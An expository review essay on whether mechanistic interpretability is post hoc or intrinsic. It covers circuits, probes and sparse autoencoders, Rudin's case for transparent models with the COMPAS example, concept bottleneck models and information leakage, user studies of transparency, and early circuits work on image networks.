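# Mechanistic interpretability as a post hoc or an intrinsic approach to understanding neural networks

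## What post hoc, intrinsic and mechanistic interpretability mean

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a neural network gives the outputs it does. This is difficult because engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but nobody decides what each number inside the network is for. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the outputs on the training data are right. Testing the finished network on more inputs has limited value. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical outputs can compute them in quite different ways, one of them using a shortcut that fails on other inputs.

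In post hoc interpretability, researchers study a finished network with tools that played no part in making it. In intrinsic interpretability, they constrain the architecture or the training so that the resulting network is readable, and the variables in the explanation are then variables the model computes with. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and the causal steps between them. Researchers have mostly practised it on finished networks, so many writers classify it as post hoc, while others treat it as a separate category. The disagreement is partly about terminology.

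### The parts of a network

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how language models handle the sentiment of a film review in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Their test case is small enough to serve as an example throughout. The input says that a movie was incredible and that the writer enjoyed it, then ends with "This movie is" for the model to complete. The model should continue with a word like "great" after a favourable review and "terrible" after an unfavourable one. The model is GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots.

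A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Many of the units in those layers are neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary from review to review.

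Each token position also has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads add information that they copy from other token positions. Blocks of neurons, known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on one position at a time. If aₖ and mₖ stand for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add, the stream after n layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

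where h₀ is the vector the token started with. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, most of which, according to Barez and colleagues, folds into the neighbouring weights.) The sum is what makes transformers convenient to take apart. Each component's contribution is a separate term, so a researcher can remove one, let the later layers recompute, and see what changes at the end.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as positive sentiment. Researchers often look for it as a direction, meaning a fixed vector φ for which the product φ·h is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the field uses "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the property in the text that it represents. Many neurons are polysemantic,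 meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things rather than to one feature. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A circuit is a small set of connected parts (heads, neurons or features) that carries out one behaviour.

Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Using the average avoids feeding later layers a value that never normally occurs. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with one copied from a run on a different input. Tigges and colleagues paired texts that differ only in their key words, such as one that calls a movie great and one that calls it terrible, and copied activations from one run into the other, one component at a time. If copying the output of a single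 attention head changes the model's completion from negative to positive, that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two texts. Researchers can also patch an activation along a single direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

Interventions can also test faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a human. A map showing that a head puts most of its weight on "incredible" is plausible, but it may be wrong about the computation, since earlier experiments found that very different attention patterns can yield the same prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish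 two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. A rule such as "count the positive words" might have behavioural faithfulness, reproducing GPT-2's endings on every test review, without matching the steps GPT-2 takes to produce them.

For circuits, Barez and colleagues turn the idea into two scores. Let M be a measure of performance on the behaviour in question, and S the circuit:

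necessity = 1 − M(model with S ablated) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(model with everything except S ablated) / M(whole model)

A circuit that scored 1 on both would account for the whole behaviour, but real circuits fall short. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Redundancy is one reason the scores are hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng note that if two heads do the same job, ablating either one alone has almost no effect, but ablating both has a large effect.

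### When the explanation arises, and whether its variables do the work

People who argue over these terms tend to confuse two separate questions. The first is whether the explanation comes after training or training itself produces it. The second is whether the variables the explanation names lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one changes the result.

A simple linear classifier stores one number per word, such as +2 for "incredible" and −2 for "horrible", and calls a review positive if its words add up to more than zero. These numbers are both the explanation and the entire computation, and they are already readable when training ends. Lowering the weight on "incredible" to +1 makes each occurrence of the word count for exactly one point less. But "not" also adds the same number wherever it appears, so the classifier cannot reverse the effect of the word that follows.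 GPT-2 small has a way to do this. Tigges and colleagues took 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", and measured activation along a sentiment direction at the negated word in layers 1 and 10. When they used a direction found by clustering, the measurement flipped between the two layers in 96% of cases.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Here it could be a logistic regression that takes the residual stream at the adjective and predicts "positive" or "negative". It is added after GPT-2 has been trained, and GPT-2 runs exactly the same without it. The direction the probe finds, however, may be part of GPT-2's computation. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded, but, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, this doesn't show that the model uses that information. Testing whether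 it does requires intervening on the direction.

Tigges and colleagues looked for the sentiment direction with five methods and found similar directions, with cosine similarities between 73% and 99%, while a random direction never exceeded 2.4%. The logistic-regression probe was the best of the five at identifying sentiment. Its most extreme tokens were positive or negative as predicted 89% of the time, against 86% for distributed alignment search, a method that fits the direction by how far swapping it moves the output. The probe's direction was much less effective for changing the model's output. The team made 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and swapped the activation along one direction in Pythia-1.4b, a larger open model. The swap reversed the model's output 16.8% of the time along the probe's direction, 53.5% along the direction from alignment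 search, and 0.6% along a random direction. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is loose. Still, the probe had found something that the model uses, but had captured it less well than its accuracy suggests.

The same team then traced a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some of these heads read the adjective and the verb and write sentiment information to the last "movie" in the prompt. Others read from all three places and write to the final position, where the model produces its next word. "Movie" is an odd place to collect this information because the word has no sentiment of its own, but the pattern also appeared elsewhere. In a test on the Treebank, removing the sentiment direction everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%, and removing it only at the commas reduced it by 36%, an effect that a probe on adjectives would have been unlikely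 to reveal.

Like the probe, the circuit came after training. But its nodes are GPT-2's own heads, which are part of the computation that produces the model's output, as the linear classifier's weights are in that model. Much of the argument over how to classify mechanistic interpretability comes from this mixed case. The circuit also gives a narrower explanation than the linear classifier does. It covers only one template, the researchers supplied the descriptions of the heads, and the same heads may have other functions on other text.

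Some circuits include parts that don't belong to the model being studied. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites them as a few active features from a large dictionary. Those features belong to the second network, and the model runs the same without it. Some circuit methods that Barez and colleagues describe replace the model's MLPs with a more readable approximation made of such features, keep the original attention heads, and trace the circuit inside this replacement model. The resulting diagram is much easier to read than one of whole heads and MLP blocks, but it shows a circuit in the replacement model and may miss whatever that model fails to reproduce from the original.

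| Explanation | When it arises | Are its variables on the model's own path? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear classifier | Through training | Yes, all of them |
| Probe on activations | After training | The probe, no; the direction it finds, only if an intervention shows it |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | After training | No; interventions can test whether it matches something that is |
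| Circuit of attention heads | After training | Yes, though people supply the labels |
| Circuit in a replacement model | After training | Partly: original attention, substitute MLPs |

### Where mechanistic work belongs

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, divide interpretability methods into post hoc and intrinsic. Post hoc methods apply external tools to a fixed model, and range from scoring the importance of each input word to sparse autoencoders and causal interventions on attention heads. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the "critical computation path", so that modifying them directly alters the output, a criterion they call causal necessity. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) and *From Observation to Insight* (2026) also classify circuit analysis as post hoc.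 The latter objects that mechanistic and other post hoc methods treat training and explanation as separate processes, and so provide no way to guide what the network learns.

The path test can be run in practice, and it separates a readable component from a probe added afterwards. But the nine sentiment heads also pass it, because ablating them changes the output. Gao and colleagues could reply that a head is not an *interpretable* component until somebody has worked out what it does, whereas a variable that a designer labelled "positive sentiment" is one from the start. That seems right, but it distinguishes the two cases by timing rather than by causal necessity. Gao and colleagues also apply the test loosely to intrinsic designs. They count several as intrinsic even though information can bypass the readable part through a side channel, which leaves only partial fidelity between structure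 and behaviour.

Kadem and Zheng make mechanistic interpretability a third category, beside models that are transparent by design and post hoc explanations. Their typical post hoc method is SHAP, which divides the credit for one prediction among the input features without examining the model's internals. Mechanistic work reverse-engineers how a model solves a whole class of problems, and grouping it with methods like SHAP hides that difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also separates the two. It requires a mechanistic explanation to be localized, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions, and it does not accept a saliency map or a linear probe alone. Kadem and Zheng classify a picture of a head's attention weights as post hoc and ablating the same head as mechanistic, though they concede that the categories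 overlap. The drawback of a third category is that it suggests a model could not be both transparent by design and suitable for mechanistic study.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use a spectrum with intrinsically interpretable models at one end, post hoc explanations at the other and mechanistic work in between. This placement makes sense because current mechanistic methods approximate faithfulness, while a transparent model has it by structure. A spectrum also allows for degrees, which the 60–80% figure for circuits suggests are needed. But it does not show whether an explanation consists of the model's own parts. A circuit of heads and a dictionary of autoencoder features would both sit somewhere in the middle, although only the circuit consists of such parts.

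A fourth option is to stop treating the three terms as competing labels. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, sorts 140 mechanistic papers by whether the analysis happens before training (which it labels intrinsic), during training or after it. Analysis of fully trained models is by far the most common. In this scheme, "mechanistic" describes the kind of study and "post hoc" describes when the analysis happens, so a paper can be both mechanistic and intrinsic.

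The formal definitions support this reading, since none of them mentions a date. Barez and colleagues ask for engagement with a model's internals and for causal claims backed by intervention. By that definition, a probe can become mechanistic once someone uses the direction it finds to change the model's behaviour. Their survey also has a section on models designed to be readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that concern the model itself (not the larger software system around it), refer to real entities, trace causes step by step and could turn out false. Usage is looser than these definitions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing long predates the mechanistic label but now often goes under it.

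It seems best, then, to use "post hoc" and "intrinsic" for where the readability comes from, and "mechanistic" for what the explanation contains. Davies and Khakzar (2024) raise a related concern about the field's name in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They call the study of black-box models "interpretation", because researchers do it to a model, and keep "interpretability" for the state of being readable. Most mechanistic work so far has been interpretation in their sense.

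### Building the structure in

Circuit researchers hope to find a small number of parts, each with one job and few connections, but standard training does not reward a network for having such parts. The main remaining question is whether designers can build in that structure on purpose, and what they would give up by doing so.

Barez and colleagues see no reason in principle why designers could not restrict superposition, which they treat as a consequence of what standard architectures permit. They distinguish two kinds of restriction. A semantic restriction fixes the meanings in advance. In a concept bottleneck, for example, every prediction has to pass through a layer of variables that people have named, such as acting and plot for a film review. A structural restriction leaves the meanings open and limits the wiring, for instance by allowing each neuron only a few connections. Named concepts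 give the model built-in labels, but these cover only the concepts on the list. Sparse wiring should make the parts easier to study, but researchers still have to do so after training, by ablation. A structurally constrained model thus combines intrinsic design with post hoc analysis. Although Gao and colleagues separate the two approaches, they recommend using post hoc tools to check whether an intrinsic design has worked.

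Making a model transparent by construction can reduce its capability or require extra computation. The linear classifier is the extreme case, since it is fully readable but cannot handle the word "not". For a long time, models that were transparent by construction were roughly of this kind. Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, a company that trains readable language models, reject the assumption that transparency must reduce capability. Gao and colleagues are more cautious. They note in their April 2026 survey that most intrinsic designs had been tested only at small or moderate scales, and that the field had no accepted measure of intrinsic interpretability. Researchers often report sparsity instead, but a sparse feature can still respond to unrelated things or lack any stable meaning for a human reader.

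## 2016 to 2021: the argument for models that are transparent by design

In the mid-2010s, machine learning papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the term covers several distinct properties, and that people ask for them when a test score leaves out something they care about. One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients safe, and the model's accuracy on held-out data would not have revealed the problem.

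Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts other useful information from a trained model. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The word-counting classifier for film reviews would be simulatable with a vocabulary of twenty words, but not realistically with fifty thousand. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The large classifier is still decomposable, since each weight belongs to one word, but such meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, for example, the sign of the weight on vaccination may depend on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians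 can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but have no such guarantee for deep networks.

By these definitions, linear models are not automatically more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as also having the other two properties. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can work through a three-neuron network by hand even if nobody can prove anything about its training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three categories.

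Lipton's post hoc methods include written justifications, saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input most affect the output) and lists of similar training examples. Developers can use them without giving up accuracy. But they may end up optimizing explanations to satisfy people, and so produce plausible but misleading ones. Lipton also said that the division is not absolute, since some post hoc techniques are attempts to work out what a model's parameters do. Mechanistic interpretability fits that description well, since researchers look for decomposability in a finished network.

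### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Lipton did not recommend either approach in general, but Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who develops interpretable models, recommended transparency by design. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop relying on explanations of black boxes and use models that people can read. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. She usually uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs.

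Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched everything the black box computes would be equal to it, and nobody would need the black box any more. Suppose the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A user who can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong can't rely on it in any particular case. Rudin concludes that the user can't trust the black box either.

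Even near-perfect agreement would show only behavioural faithfulness, since the second model may rely on different inputs. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the US data that Rudin's group has used, so an explanation model could predict a risk score quite well from race although the original model never used it. Saliency maps have a different problem. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

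Rudin's dilemma is convincing for explanations that copy the whole model, but less so for statements about one part of it. "Ablating this attention head lowers accuracy by a third" may be exactly true while covering very little of the model. The 90% step also depends on the user not knowing where the explanation fails. Engineers often use approximations whose range of validity they know. But explanations of neural networks rarely come with such a range, so this part of Rudin's objection also applies to mechanistic work. If a circuit accounts for only part of a behaviour, the case that matters may be in the part it leaves unexplained.

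### The criminal-risk example

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race could appear in a linear approximation without playing any part in the original. Outsiders therefore could not determine whether COMPAS was fair by approximating its secret formula.

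The complexity of COMPAS also creates errors of its own. The score requires more than 130 pieces of information, which people type in. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that fits in four lines:

- If the person is 18–20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
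- Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules. It looks for the list that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.005, a rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases to earn its place. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS discards whole families of lists as soon as it can prove that none of them will beat the best one so far. It therefore finds a list that is provably optimal by this measure, and for the COMPAS data it did so in under a minute.

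*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) tested CORELS on ProPublica's records of 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. CORELS correctly predicted whether a person would face a new charge within two years in 66.5% of held-out cases, and COMPAS in 66.0%. Both figures are low, since about 46% of the people faced a new charge and always predicting "no" would have been right about 54% of the time. When the team allowed rules about race, none of the optimal lists used one.

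The comparison shows that a secret formula with 130 inputs had no advantage over three rules, but not how the rules would compare with a complex model that had learned from the same data. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. For evidence on such models, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

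### Many equally good models

Rudin argues that people who accept black boxes often assume, without checking, that a readable model would predict less accurately. She reproduces a well-known chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and points out that it has no units on its axes and no data behind it. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and correcting mistakes in the data brought much larger gains. The organizers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well.

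Why should a readable model do so well? Rudin's answer uses what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in some class F whose training error L is within a margin θ of the lowest error that any model in the class achieves:

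Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ }

If this set is large and varied, some of its members may be simple. Semenova and colleagues make the intuition precise in several ways. The easiest version imagines that the simple models are a random sample from the larger class. If a fraction r of all models are good, and k of the models are simple, the chance that at least one simple model is good is at least

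1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r at 1%, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good. But simple models are not a random sample, and they could all lie far from the good ones. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumptions behind this version, so they prove another result under different ones. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and small changes to a model cause only small changes in its error, then several simple and accurate models must exist.

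The second result helps show where the argument is strong. Decision trees approximate a smooth function by cutting the input space into pieces and assigning each a constant value. In one of the standard bounds that Semenova and colleagues list, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of pieces and d the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the error takes 4 times as many pieces with two inputs, about 1,000 times as many with ten, and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a good simple model of images may still exist, but the theory gives no reason to expect one built from raw pixels.

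Semenova and colleagues examined 52 public datasets, using decision trees and polynomial models. In every dataset, allowing more complex models eventually stopped reducing the training error. They also suggest running several standard algorithms as a quick test. If their accuracy is similar, a search for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile. Rudin limits her strongest claims to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels or sound files and deep learning has large advantages.

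For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities to reach a decision. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The comparison is part of the computation, but a deep network still produces the similarity measure, so a user can see that two patches count as alike without knowing why. The argument had even less support for language, because the transparent models of the time were too limited for complex tasks, as Gao and colleagues note.

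Rudin also concedes that interpretable models take more work, because they need expert knowledge and finding the best one can be a very hard computational problem. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a mistake could deprive somebody of their liberty or harm their health, and proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review that she co-wrote, proposes a stricter rule, under which the deployer would have to prove that no such model exists. Because this is hard to prove, black boxes would rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions, according to the review.

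### Concept bottleneck models

If raw pixels are the obstacle, one answer is to let a deep network turn them into meaningful variables and base the decision on those. Researchers had tried this for recognizing faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks. One function, g, maps an input x to a list of human-named concepts, and a second function, f, maps the concepts to the prediction:

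prediction = f(g(x))

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the model predicts the severity of arthritis. The second function does not take the X-ray as input.

Training needs examples in which people have labelled both the answer y and the concepts c. One loss, L_Y, measures errors in the final prediction, and another, L_C, measures errors in the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. An independent bottleneck trains g to predict the concepts and trains f on the true concept labels. A sequential bottleneck trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions. A joint bottleneck trains both at once to minimize

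L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

summed over the training examples. Here λ sets how much the concepts matter. At zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that is free to use the bottleneck for anything.

The team used two datasets. The first had 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade on a four-point scale. The second had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The errors on held-out data follow; those for the X-rays are root-mean-square errors in grades.

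| Model in Koh and colleagues | X-ray error (grades) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On X-rays the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists already use these concepts to assign the grade, so the list covers most of what matters. On birds the bottleneck raised error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The concept labels did not cause this increase, since using them as an extra training target for an ordinary network, without forcing the prediction through them, lowered its error to 16.2%.

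The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes applied to an ordinary network after training. The probes had an average concept error of 0.68 on the X-rays, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and 9% on the birds, against 3%. If people know in advance which concepts they want, it seems better to train for them than to hope the network has learned them.

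A user can also correct a concept. If the model predicts a bone spur and a radiologist can see that it is a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. Independent bottlenecks improved the most, presumably because their second function had been trained on true labels.

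But corrections did not always help. In a joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The model was no longer using the variables with the meanings their clinical names implied. Koh and colleagues also found, but could not explain, that corrections were less effective when the X-ray models' second function was linear, even though accuracy before the corrections was similar.

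A concept bottleneck makes only one layer of a model readable, or decomposable in Lipton's terms. A deep image network still computes the concepts, and for the knee X-rays a three-layer network turned them into a grade. Someone must also list and label the concepts in advance, which is feasible for knee X-rays but much harder for open-ended text. Designers of large language models have since adapted concept bottlenecks.

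### Concept leakage

The bottleneck makes a model transparent only if each concept variable carries no information beyond the concept it is named for. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that the variables in jointly trained models encoded more than their concepts. Joint training rewards the model for passing along anything that helps with the final answer, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that it is not the only cause of the problem, which they called information leakage.

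Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a model to classify the remaining digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so they carried no information, and a model that used them should have been right 50% of the time. The researchers first trained the concept network without reference to the task, then froze it and trained a second network on its outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time.

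The extra information came from the model's degrees of confidence. A concept network usually produces a probability that depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Different digits lie at different distances, so even very small probabilities give some information about which digit is present. The names of the concepts had almost no bearing on whether a model could use this information. In another test, the team replaced the human concepts with random divisions of the space of possible images. With 100 of these random concepts, a model using probabilities could tell odd digits from even ones 92.4% of the time, compared with 99% for a model that saw the pixels.

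Leakage can also hide a gap in the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues created artificial data in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but gave the bottleneck only the first two as concepts. They scored the models by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network using the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, which was possible only because its two variables also carried information about the third condition. A user who saw two familiar concepts and such a high score could easily conclude that those two concepts were enough.

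This finding casts some doubt on the bird results. The joint bottleneck misidentified fewer birds than the independent one, but joint training also allowed the meanings of its concepts to change more, so part of its advantage may have been leakage. Leakage would also explain why correcting a concept can make predictions worse, since overwriting the variable deletes any other information it encoded. It also limits the path test that Gao and colleagues use, because a leaky concept passes the test even though its label is misleading.

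The obvious remedies for leakage only partly worked. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed variable to absorb the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably. They also tried a method that removes correlations between concepts, but each concept's representation still contained information about the others. Rounding every probability to yes or no removes the main source of leakage, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage specifically to unrounded values. But a long enough list of yes-or-no answers also describes the input in detail, and 100 random concepts still gave 78.3% accuracy after rounding. Another option is to add a side channel that lets the model use the input directly, so that less extra information has to pass through the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already noted that a user who corrects a concept then can't be sure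 that the side channel isn't also carrying information about it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still called leakage the most fundamental drawback of training with labelled concepts. However, leakage can help identify a poor list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a model that uses probabilities with one that uses rounded values. If the first is much more accurate, the list is probably incomplete or irrelevant, and experts should revise it.

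### Whether people benefit from a transparent model

Lipton's simulatability concerns what people can do, so it needs testing on people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no standard protocol exists for this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, registering their hypotheses before each one. The participants, recruited online, estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

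All participants saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some were shown a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others one that used eight. Half saw the model's coefficients, and the rest saw only its output. For each test apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predicted prices far too high.

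In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although accepting the model's prediction would have been more accurate on average than adjusting it. For the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's inflated price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, produced the same pattern. In both experiments, the fully visible eight-feature model was the hardest to predict and led to the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

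In the third experiment, 1,000 participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of transparency disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the coefficients again did worse, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who received it. This fits their explanation, information overload, and suggests that such a warning is a simple remedy.

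Every participant in these experiments used a linear model, and only the display varied. The experiments did not test post hoc explanations, so they do not favour such explanations over transparent design. The participants were also members of the public with one task and a few minutes of practice, whereas Rudin has judges, doctors and analysts in mind. *Interpretable Machine Learning* mentions the study among human experiments with "interesting and sometimes nonintuitive results", but does not change its recommendation.

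Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that transparency was useful to them as researchers. They could see from the coefficients that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the rest of the apartment was like. They could therefore predict which apartments it would misprice and build their test cases accordingly. They write that this would have been harder with a black box.

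## 2020 to 2022: circuits, superposition and the first attempt to train it away

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI argued that people could learn a great deal from a finished network's weights by studying a few neurons at a time. This was possible, they argued, even though nobody can read a deep network as directly as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' price model, in which a single coefficient gave the value of a bathroom. They made three claims, which they described as speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, or often to single neurons. The second was that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence for the third claim was anecdotal and consisted of a few simple features found in several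 image models.

### Circuits in an image model

Most of the group's examples came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In one of its early layers, a family of neurons responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. To test this, Olah and colleagues generated images that maximized a neuron's activation, and got curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated it most, and showed it artificial curves of many orientations. When they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next took over.

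They then looked at how the network builds these detectors. InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a grid of weights, here five by five, with one weight for each relative position. The main inputs to a curve detector are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. When a simpler detector has the same orientation as the curve detector, the positive weights in its grid lie along an arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The curve detector therefore becomes more active when the simpler one detects short, correctly oriented pieces of curve all along the arc. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they suppress the curve detector. For a curve detector with a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

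The curve circuit, unlike the saliency maps that Rudin criticized, shows how the network detects curves in enough detail for someone to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, and found that its neurons responded to curves of many radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's do. The explanation is still incomplete. Olah and colleagues note that many smaller weights feed into the curve detectors for reasons they don't understand, and that their tests can't rule out rare cases where something else activates the detectors.

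Claims about circuits of this kind could also be tested, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing a weight will do. On this basis, Olah and colleagues thought interpretability could become something like a natural science, with many small claims about circuits eventually adding up to claims about a whole model. They traced a larger circuit across four layers, in which separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right, inhibit each other, and then feed into neurons that respond to both.

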